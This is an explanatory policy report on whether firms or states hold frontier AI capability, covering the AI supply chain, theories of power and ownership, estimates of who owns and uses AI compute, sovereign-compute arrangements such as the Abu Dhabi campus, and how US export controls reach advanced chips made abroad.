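# Where frontier AI capability resides: firms, states or both

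## What does it mean to hold frontier AI capability?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability existing at the time. Very few organisations can make one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes them as firms in the United States and China, and puts the two countries' share of the relevant compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models) at about ninety per cent. It calls these countries "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

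The American companies that train frontier models are private and spend mostly private money. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts this with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public funding drove the discoveries. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. Segal concludes that the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of their weaknesses reside mainly in the companies' labs.

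Yet on 12 June 2026 a letter from the US government led one of those companies, Anthropic, to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world. Anthropic, not the government, had built the models, so it is far from obvious which of them had the capability in the sense that matters for politics. People who design international rules for AI need an answer, but they disagree about who counts as a "capability holder", meaning an actor that gets a seat or a duty in the rule-making because it has frontier AI capability.

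### From chip to user

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divide the AI supply chain into five layers. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) list hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large, general-purpose models) and applications. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* summarises a February 2026 bulletin from the same bank, which uses a slightly different set of five layers and places large US technology firms in all of them. Following one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, through the layers makes them easier to understand.

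Frontier AI capability starts with chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the processors that most developers train on but owns no chip factories. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each of these firms is hard to replace, so its stage of the supply chain is a chokepoint, meaning that it has so few suppliers that whoever governs them can cut others off. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments therefore have some influence over a model before anyone has trained it.

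The chips then go into a data centre, which the developer often rents. Oracle, one of the few very large data-centre owners known as hyperscalers, announced on 20 November 2026 that the AI campus it supplies to OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had hosted training for GPT-6 Astra. The source is weak because it is a machine-generated news flash (DoNews' *Oracle完成OpenAI合作所需租金筹集，Abilene园区已投入GPT-6训练*), though the announcement it relays concerns Oracle's own deal with OpenAI. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI also leases a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy.

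OpenAI trains its models itself, and its staff choose the data, write the code and decide how long to run it. Training repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside the model, called the weights, until the model's outputs improve. When training stops, the weights stay fixed. Although they cost a lot of money to produce, the weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without OpenAI's help.

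How a developer releases a model affects who controls it. With API access, users reach the model over the internet while its weights (the model's adjustable numbers, also called parameters) stay with the developer or its cloud provider. The developer can cut off any user at any time. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra this way. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI chose this approach for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it presented on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July. Moonshot cannot take back copies once people have downloaded them.

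### Six powers that "control" runs together

Somebody who claims that a firm or a state "controls" frontier AI might mean at least six different things.

| Power | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Produce | Train a frontier model | OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra |
| Run | Operate a finished model on its own or rented chips | A university runs Kimi K3 from downloaded weights |
| Withhold | Keep back a model it already has | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners |
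| Block | Stop someone else from supplying or using a model | The US government bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models |
| Compel | Make a developer accept a use it has refused | The Pentagon presses Anthropic to lift limits on military use |
| Replace | Get an equivalent from another supplier | A ministry that loses an American model switches to an open-weight one |

Running a model is much easier than producing one. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can manage control over inference (running a trained model), over deployment and over their own data. Training at the leaders' pace is out of reach for nearly all of them, since the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year. And the model a state can download may not be the best one going. In a joint British and American government assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 got to step 17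 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. (The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had quite the same thing.)

Withholding and blocking look the same to a user who has lost access. Both happened in June 2026. The US government used an export control, a rule that requires official permission to send goods, software or technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company had to disable the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic also complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security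 concern. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. The government therefore blocked only foreigners, and Anthropic withheld the models from Americans because it could not quickly tell the two groups apart.

The government justified the controls on national security grounds. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, described official worries about misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) called a review of those concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for and fix security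 risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. By blocking models, even for less than three weeks, a government can gain some power over what their developer does next.

OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, though no order required it to. Measuring state control by counting legal orders would miss this case.

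A government can stop a use of a model more easily than it can compel one. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over military use of Anthropic's Claude models. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked that the military not use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. The Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Segal reads as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On either account, the designation penalises Anthropic but does not produce a Claude that works on the government's terms. To get a model that does, the government needs someone to do the engineering, or it has to find another supplier.

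Having a power is also different from knowing when to use it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argue that different actors hold them, with no structure connecting them. Outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Governments can regulate, but only within their borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and step in while that can still change the outcome. By that standard, a government that has a sweeping legal power but cannot see what happens inside the labs has less control than its laws suggest.

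### Two tools from theory

Political scientists disagreed about how to measure power long before frontier AI existed, and Jeffrey Hart's *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976) groups their methods into three. The first counts an actor's resources, such as armies, oil or money in 1976 and chips, weights and researchers in AI. The second measures whether the actor gets others to do what they otherwise would not. The third measures how far the actor determines events and outcomes.

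Hart preferred the outcomes approach, mainly because only it accounts for interdependence and collective action. In his example, no OPEC member could afford to raise the price of oil alone, since buyers would go elsewhere, but the members could raise it together. Counting one member's barrels would not reveal this. He also noted how often states escape pressure by finding a new partner, as Iceland did when it moved trade from Britain to the Soviet Union in 1953, and Cuba did when it moved trade from the United States to the Soviet Union in 1959–60. This power to replace a partner can reduce another party's power to block to a nuisance.

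The three measures give different results for June 2026. By resources, Anthropic had the weights and the expertise, while the government had the legal authority. By control over actors, the government plainly won, because Anthropic complied at once. By control over outcomes, the result is less clear, because American customers lost access to models that the directive had left open to them, and the models came back after a negotiation.

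Baldwin (1979) warns in *Power Analysis and World Politics* that a claim about power means little until it specifies who is influencing whom, and over what. This applies to all three measures. Resources that win one contest may be useless in another, and Baldwin compares the disappointed great power to a player holding a great bridge hand in a poker game. Legal authority over exports helps a government keep a model away from foreigners, but does much less to help it get a better model quickly. The government also has to use that authority. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) recounts that the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, but its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

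The other tool comes from the economics of contracts. Grossman and Hart (Oliver, not Jeffrey) start *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) from the fact that no contract covers everything. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights of control over it, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their simplest case, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies, the book sells well, and the publisher wants another run. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

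Their model has two firms and two dates. At date 0 the managers sign a contract and then make investments, *a*₁ and *a*₂, that pay off mainly within the relationship. At date 1 somebody must decide how to use each firm's assets, *q*₁ and *q*₂. The contract cannot specify the investments or the decisions, so it can only allocate ownership, and the owner of firm *i* chooses *q*ᵢ. The parties may renegotiate at date 1 at no cost, and they will then reach an efficient decision whoever owns the firms. But ownership determines who gets the larger share of the gains, and a manager who expects a small share invests less.

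In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) illustrates this with a power plant next to a coal mine. Ten years in, the plant turns out to need low-ash coal, but the contract does not mention ash. The mine's owner can demand a high price because coal from elsewhere costs too much to bring in. Economists call this hold-up. Buying the mine beforehand would have solved the problem, unless the mine's manager is indispensable. In that case she can demand very high pay even as an employee, and the purchase would hardly have been worth making.

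The analogy carries over to AI fairly well. A developer that trains in a rented data centre depends on the owner for anything the lease doesn't cover, though renting from several owners gives some protection. An API customer owns no copy of the weights, so the developer decides anything the terms of service don't cover. A state that seized a developer's buildings and weights might be in the same position as the plant that bought the mine if the researchers were hard to replace.

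The theory is weakest on the state itself. In Grossman and Hart's definition, an owner has every right over a machine except those it has given away and those that "the government or some other party" has taken by force. That exception matters little in a dispute between a printer and a publisher, but with frontier AI it covers the export directive and much else that governments did in 2026.

### Two readings of "capability holder"

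On one reading, frontier AI capability belongs to whoever can build and run a frontier model, which means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and a few others. The main reason to take this reading seriously comes from Chesterman, who points out that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

On the other reading, the holder is the coercive controller, the actor that can lawfully or forcibly stop a developer or change what it does. This is first the developer's home state, where it is based and whose law governs it, so chiefly the United States and China. It might also include governments that control a chokepoint, such as the Netherlands. In support of this reading, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that both producer states have shown that their laws let them choose which foreign countries get frontier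 models, and that they are willing to do so.

Under these readings, firms and states might both hold capability at once, over different things. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to treating the relationship between them as zero-sum. A government can weaken a developer with fines or export controls and strengthen it with subsidies or priority access to chips. A developer can resist regulation or supply the state with military and surveillance tools.

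Still, someone has to decide whom to invite to negotiations over AI rules. Many states are already absent from AI rule-making. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. Those absent states would negotiate with companies if builders hold the capability, but mostly with two governments if coercive controllers hold it.

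The choice also affects who can be bound by an agreement. States make treaties and companies ordinarily do not. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members commit to bringing their legislation on digital technologies into line with international law, but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. A home state's promise is worth something only if the state can make its developers keep it, which takes the power to compel as well as to block. A developer's promise has the opposite weakness, because its home state may prevent the developer from keeping it. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, had no contractual remedy.

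## Who owns the computing power, and who uses it?

Compute is easier to count than the other inputs to frontier AI, because chips are physical goods and most of the companies that sell them publish accounts. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and machines they rent abroad. Epoch's list of named owners includes no governments.

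It doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic either, which train some of the world's strongest models but own almost none of the chips they use.

### Counting chips and assigning owners

AI chips differ a lot in speed, so Epoch converts them all into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit speed. If an owner has *n*ᵢ chips of type *i*, and each can do *r*ᵢ trillion 8-bit operations per second, then

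H100-equivalents = Σ *n*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ / 1,979

where 1,979 is the figure on the H100's specification sheet. Google's TPUv7 chip does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Amazon's Trainium2 manages 1,299 trillion and counts as about two-thirds of an H100. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead.

This measures theoretical speed. How useful a chip is in practice depends on the job, so comparisons between chips from different makers are rougher than comparisons between two Nvidia fleets.

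Working out who owns the chips takes more guesswork, because nobody publishes a register of buyers. Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre sales. Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the split against each company's reported capital spending. It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

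Big customers also get discounts, so they buy more chips per dollar. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, their chips per dollar exceed the market average by a factor of (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*). With *h* at one half and *d* at 10%, the factor is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and Epoch raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly. Epoch allocates the other makers' chips more simply, assigning Google's and Amazon's own chips to Google and Amazon, and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers.

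Epoch runs these steps many times with varied inputs and reports the range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, that range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimates of Oracle's purchases before 2025 are among the least certain, since few analysts covered them. Epoch also uses "owner" loosely, crediting xAI with all of the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis although outside investors own part of it.

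In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips a second time under "Other", and corrected its figures. The error probably explains why it first announced the hyperscalers' share as about two-thirds, since adding a million back to a world total of about 20 million would lower the share from 71% to roughly 68%.

Epoch's published share stops at the end of 2025 because the figures for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final when it did the analysis. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, the chips in the 2025 estimate would make up only 30% of the stock at the end of 2026. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown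 more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year. Even so, the 71% could be well out of date, though it isn't obvious in which direction. The hyperscalers' share had been rising, but Nvidia said its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers outside the top five.

### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a second set of estimates, covering the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These are the December 2025 figures from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with the main owners of the machines alongside.

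| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

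The OpenAI estimate is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's data centres contain roughly the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also makes a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and gets 1.64 million, close to the first.

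Anthropic's number is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Reported spending suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but by the memo's figure it had nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have grown late in the year or rented cheaper chips, which could explain the gap. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power Google and Meta own, but not how much of it goes to their frontier labs and how much to advertising, video recommendations or, in Google's case, cloud customers.

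The medians for the compute these five use add up to about 6.13 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI's 1.74 million is 10% of the world total, that total is 17.4 million, and the five together use about 35% of it.

The share of computing power used by the five frontier labs depends heavily on how long new chips take to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running by then, and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. Epoch concluded in May that the five probably used less than half. That still looks right, but the margin is narrow, and the labs' total is only a rough central figure because it adds up five medians.

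Most AI compute was probably used for something other than frontier AI. Epoch lists several places it may have gone, including smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, image and video generation, and the recommender systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Chip ownership alone therefore doesn't show who has the most capable AI. Microsoft and Amazon own enormous numbers of AI chips and have their own AI labs, but those labs appear to be much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

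The gap between owning compute and using it for frontier models may not last. In an illustration from Epoch, the two leading users, OpenAI and Anthropic, together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is 0.20 × (4/3)^*t*, which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. They could not keep quadrupling for long after that unless the world total grew faster.

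### Why the tenants depend on their landlords

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power because they need far more machines than they could have bought. At the start of 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion, while Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. The machines themselves were scarce in 2026, and by May the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year.

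The owner of computing power can decide anything the lease doesn't cover, and that right becomes more valuable in a shortage. If a developer needs twice the capacity it has leased for a training run, the owner can charge more, put another customer first or keep the chips for itself. Google is in an especially strong position because it supplies Anthropic and also trains competing models at DeepMind.

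Cloud companies also run the developers' models for their own customers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service. Counting the compute used for this as OpenAI's might increase OpenAI's fleet by up to a quarter, but Epoch leaves it out, partly because OpenAI may have no operational control over those machines and could not switch them to research. After OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving any share of Microsoft's revenue from these sales. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute behind the versions of Claude that its cloud partners sell, books the revenue and gives the partners a share.

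Companies that own computing power also depend on the AI developers that rent it. Amazon put about 700,000 Trainium2 chips into a campus in Indiana that it built for Anthropic, by far the largest outside user of those chips. OpenAI is Oracle's biggest cloud customer. If either developer left, the owner would need to find other customers for a very large amount of capacity, so it has good reason not to demand too much of the developer.

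Both developers have also been adding suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic expanded its deals with Amazon and Google and signed up CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, which trains a competing model. By October, *'The Gang's All Here' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) was describing Anthropic as the biggest customer of SpaceX's AI business. The developers may end up owning more of their computing power. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, and *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) says that the labs are becoming hyperscalers.

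Having more suppliers strengthens Anthropic's bargaining position with Amazon but gives it very little leverage with the US government, because Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX are all American companies.

### What governments own

Governments used to own most of the biggest machines. In 2019, many of the leading systems were ones like Summit, which belonged to a US national laboratory. Epoch AI, in a separate dataset of AI supercomputers, finds that the private share of computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, doubling about every 14 months, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year.

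States outside China probably own much less than 17% of all AI chips, though Epoch has no breakdown that would settle it. The other 20% in the supercomputer dataset can't be used as the state share of all chips, because that dataset covers only large clusters. Epoch's ownership estimates, which start from chip sales, give the hyperscalers 71%, Chinese companies about 5%, CoreWeave about 4% and xAI about 3%. The remaining 17% or so is split among public laboratories, dozens of smaller cloud companies and every other business that buys its own chips. The laboratories use part of their capacity for conventional scientific computing. Epoch's "China" category groups buyers by the country they are based in, so it doesn't show the Chinese government's share.

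Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support to strengthen their national AI capacity. These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia says the customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments mostly promote the projects, while companies, often local cloud firms, own most of them. A government may therefore have no more right to use the machines than any other customer with a contract.

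Some products marketed as providing AI sovereignty come from the companies that governments worry about. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI. They can increase a country's control over its infrastructure and data, but they often rearrange its dependence on foreign suppliers. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), is more critical, and argues that these products can give the appearance of autonomy while deepening the dependence.

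Governments seem unlikely to catch up with companies because of the difference in spending. Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent about $272 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Oracle spent another $35 billion in the year to November. Not all of this went on AI. In May 2026 Epoch expected worldwide AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. Klein puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

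On the public side, TechRepublic's *Global Divide* lists a $4 billion pledge by Brazil, subsidies for AI infrastructure in India and a European Union plan to invest €200 billion. Brazil's pledge is larger than the US government's non-defence AI research budget for 2025, but it would cover only about a month of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The European sum is much larger, but it is only planned, and much of it is meant to come from private investors. Subsidies like India's can also pay for machines that private companies own.

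### Territory, provider and chip vendor

A state can have a claim on chips it doesn't own. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three ways AI compute might belong to a country: it is in the country, a company from that country owns the data centre, or a company from that country supplied the chips. They looked at nine large public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the global market.

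Quite a few countries have AI computing power on their territory. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centres) with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training. The United States had 26 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27, while Brazil was the only country with any in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. A region may contain a few thousand chips or hundreds of thousands, so the three big markets may have very different amounts of computing power despite their similar counts.

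The distribution is much more uneven when measured by capacity. Song and colleagues put 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States, 15% in China and about 10% everywhere else. China's 15% is three times the share that Epoch assigns to Chinese owners, but the two estimates measure different things with different data, so neither can be used to correct the other. Even the location of compute is uncertain, since Synergy Research Group estimates that the United States has only 54% of worldwide compute capacity.

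In the Oxford data, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centres on their territory owned by a domestic cloud provider, although the study leaves out small local firms. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a secondary summary of the same research, attributes over 95% of the accelerators to American vendors and lists only the United States and China as having domestic chip suppliers.

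These distinctions matter legally because international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far jurisdiction over companies abroad extends American influence. They recorded who operated 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share by value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total by value.

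The 48% figure is rough because Richardson and colleagues finished collecting data in 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, had poor information on China, and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Still, it is hard to dispute their basic finding that a government can get a data centre built at home and a foreign state can have legal power over the company running it. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would respond with four tiers that require more European ownership and local hosting as the work becomes more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*

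Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control. Several governments may claim the same building, and which one prevails depends on enforcement, international agreements and whether the company cooperates.

The United States and the United Arab Emirates are planning a data center campus in Abu Dhabi. At its full 5 gigawatts, it would have more than two and a half times the capacity OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025. G42, an Emirati company, is to build the campus, and American companies are to help operate it. One gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

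The campus is Emirati by territory, so the UAE can send inspectors, cut off the electricity or, in the extreme case, seize the buildings. It is mixed by provider, because G42's role gives the UAE a claim and the American operators give the United States one. It is American by chip vendor if it uses the same suppliers as nearly everyone else. The United States also set conditions in advance. According to Song and colleagues, the UAE accepted export controls and limits on working with China in return for access to advanced American compute.

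Who would win a dispute depends on what each government wanted. The UAE could shut the campus down because it is on UAE territory, whatever the operators' nationality. The United States could keep out a particular customer by giving orders to the American operators, which would work even for chips already installed. Refusing to license more chips would be slower, since the installed ones would keep running, but a data centre that stops getting new chips falls behind quickly when world capacity triples in a year. To stop OpenAI from training there, Washington could deal directly with OpenAI. The three-level scheme does not cover this last case, because it leaves out the user's nationality.

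The UAE's hardest task would be to keep the campus at the frontier against American wishes. It would have the land, power and installed chips, but would need new operators, another source of chips and, if OpenAI left, another developer's model.

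## Who can cut off the supply of advanced chips?

If the Abu Dhabi campus lost its American chips, it would struggle to find others as good, because nearly every advanced AI chip passes through the same few companies. The US government has the widest power over this trade. It claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, and since 19 November 2026 it has required a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that provide much computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese companies have still obtained many American chips, both legally and illegally. In 2026 the Chinese government also held back hundreds of thousands of chips that the US government had allowed Nvidia to sell.

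### The companies that everyone depends on

An AI chip requires Nvidia's design, TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto silicon. It also requires high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Market position | Government with direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|
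| Lithography | ASML | Only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips | Netherlands |
| Manufacture | TSMC | About 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025 | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix about 60% in mid-2025, the other two nearly all the rest | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD | Nvidia designs most of the world's AI compute | United States |

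The TSMC figure comes from the research firm TrendForce and the memory figure from Counterpoint Research. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is higher than 70%, because that total includes many older and simpler chips.

Nvidia is probably the easiest of these companies to replace. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But Google and its partner Broadcom are American too, so a buyer who switches to TPUs is still subject to US law.

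The Dutch government has a strong position of its own. It has never let ASML sell extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and in principle it could also block their export to Taiwan or the United States. But ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, so the US government could retaliate by withholding the light sources.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how a state can exploit a position like this. They argue that global networks of finance, information and production tend to concentrate around a few hubs, which handle most of the traffic, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.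 One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. The US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

A state can cut off the supply of advanced chips only if the supply chain hub is hard to bypass and the state has legal or physical authority over it. The state also needs domestic institutions that can use that authority, such as a licensing office with a clear mandate and enough staff to enforce its decisions.

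Chips meet the first two conditions well, but cutting off their supply takes effect more slowly than cutting off bank messages. A bank needs SWIFT continually to make payments, so disconnecting it hurts at once. A buyer cut off from new chips can keep running the ones it has, and the United States often doesn't know where those are. Chip tracking, the subject of one of the bills mentioned in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026), would help locate them.

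### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can block some chip sales even when neither the factory nor the buyer is American. For example, it can block the sale of Nvidia H200 chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company.

The exporter first checks whether the chip is on the control list. BIS scores chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

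TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the same as an H100, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip is on the list if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

Next, the exporter has to establish whether American law applies to the chip. Under the foreign direct product rule, it applies to a listed chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The H200 meets this condition because Nvidia designed it in the United States. The law also applies if essential equipment in the factory is itself a product of such American technology. This would usually cover a chip designed in China and made by TSMC, since advanced factories depend on American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip.

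Earlier versions of this rule for AI chips covered only some destinations, but the current one applies worldwide. BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US also claims authority over chips from Chinese companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports a May 2025 BIS warning that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking US export controls.

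Whether a chip that falls under American law needs a licence depends on where it is going, who is buying it and what they will do with it. In this example, the sale needs a licence because the buyer has a Chinese parent. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 BIS has required licences for sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is.

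BIS then reviews the application. Under a "presumption of denial" it will normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application and can attach conditions. The obligation continues to apply after the sale, so if the Malaysian subsidiary later wants to send its H200s to China, it needs permission for that too. Violators risk fines, prison and the loss of export privileges.

### From the 2022 controls to December 2026

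In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips, such as the H800, that it could still sell there. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20.

The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Companies had to start complying by 15 May 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

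Removing the diffusion rule from the regulations took another 18 months, which caused some confusion. The rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad to a different section, so companies asked whether the older requirement had gone too, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS first confirmed publicly on 31 May 2026 that it still applied.

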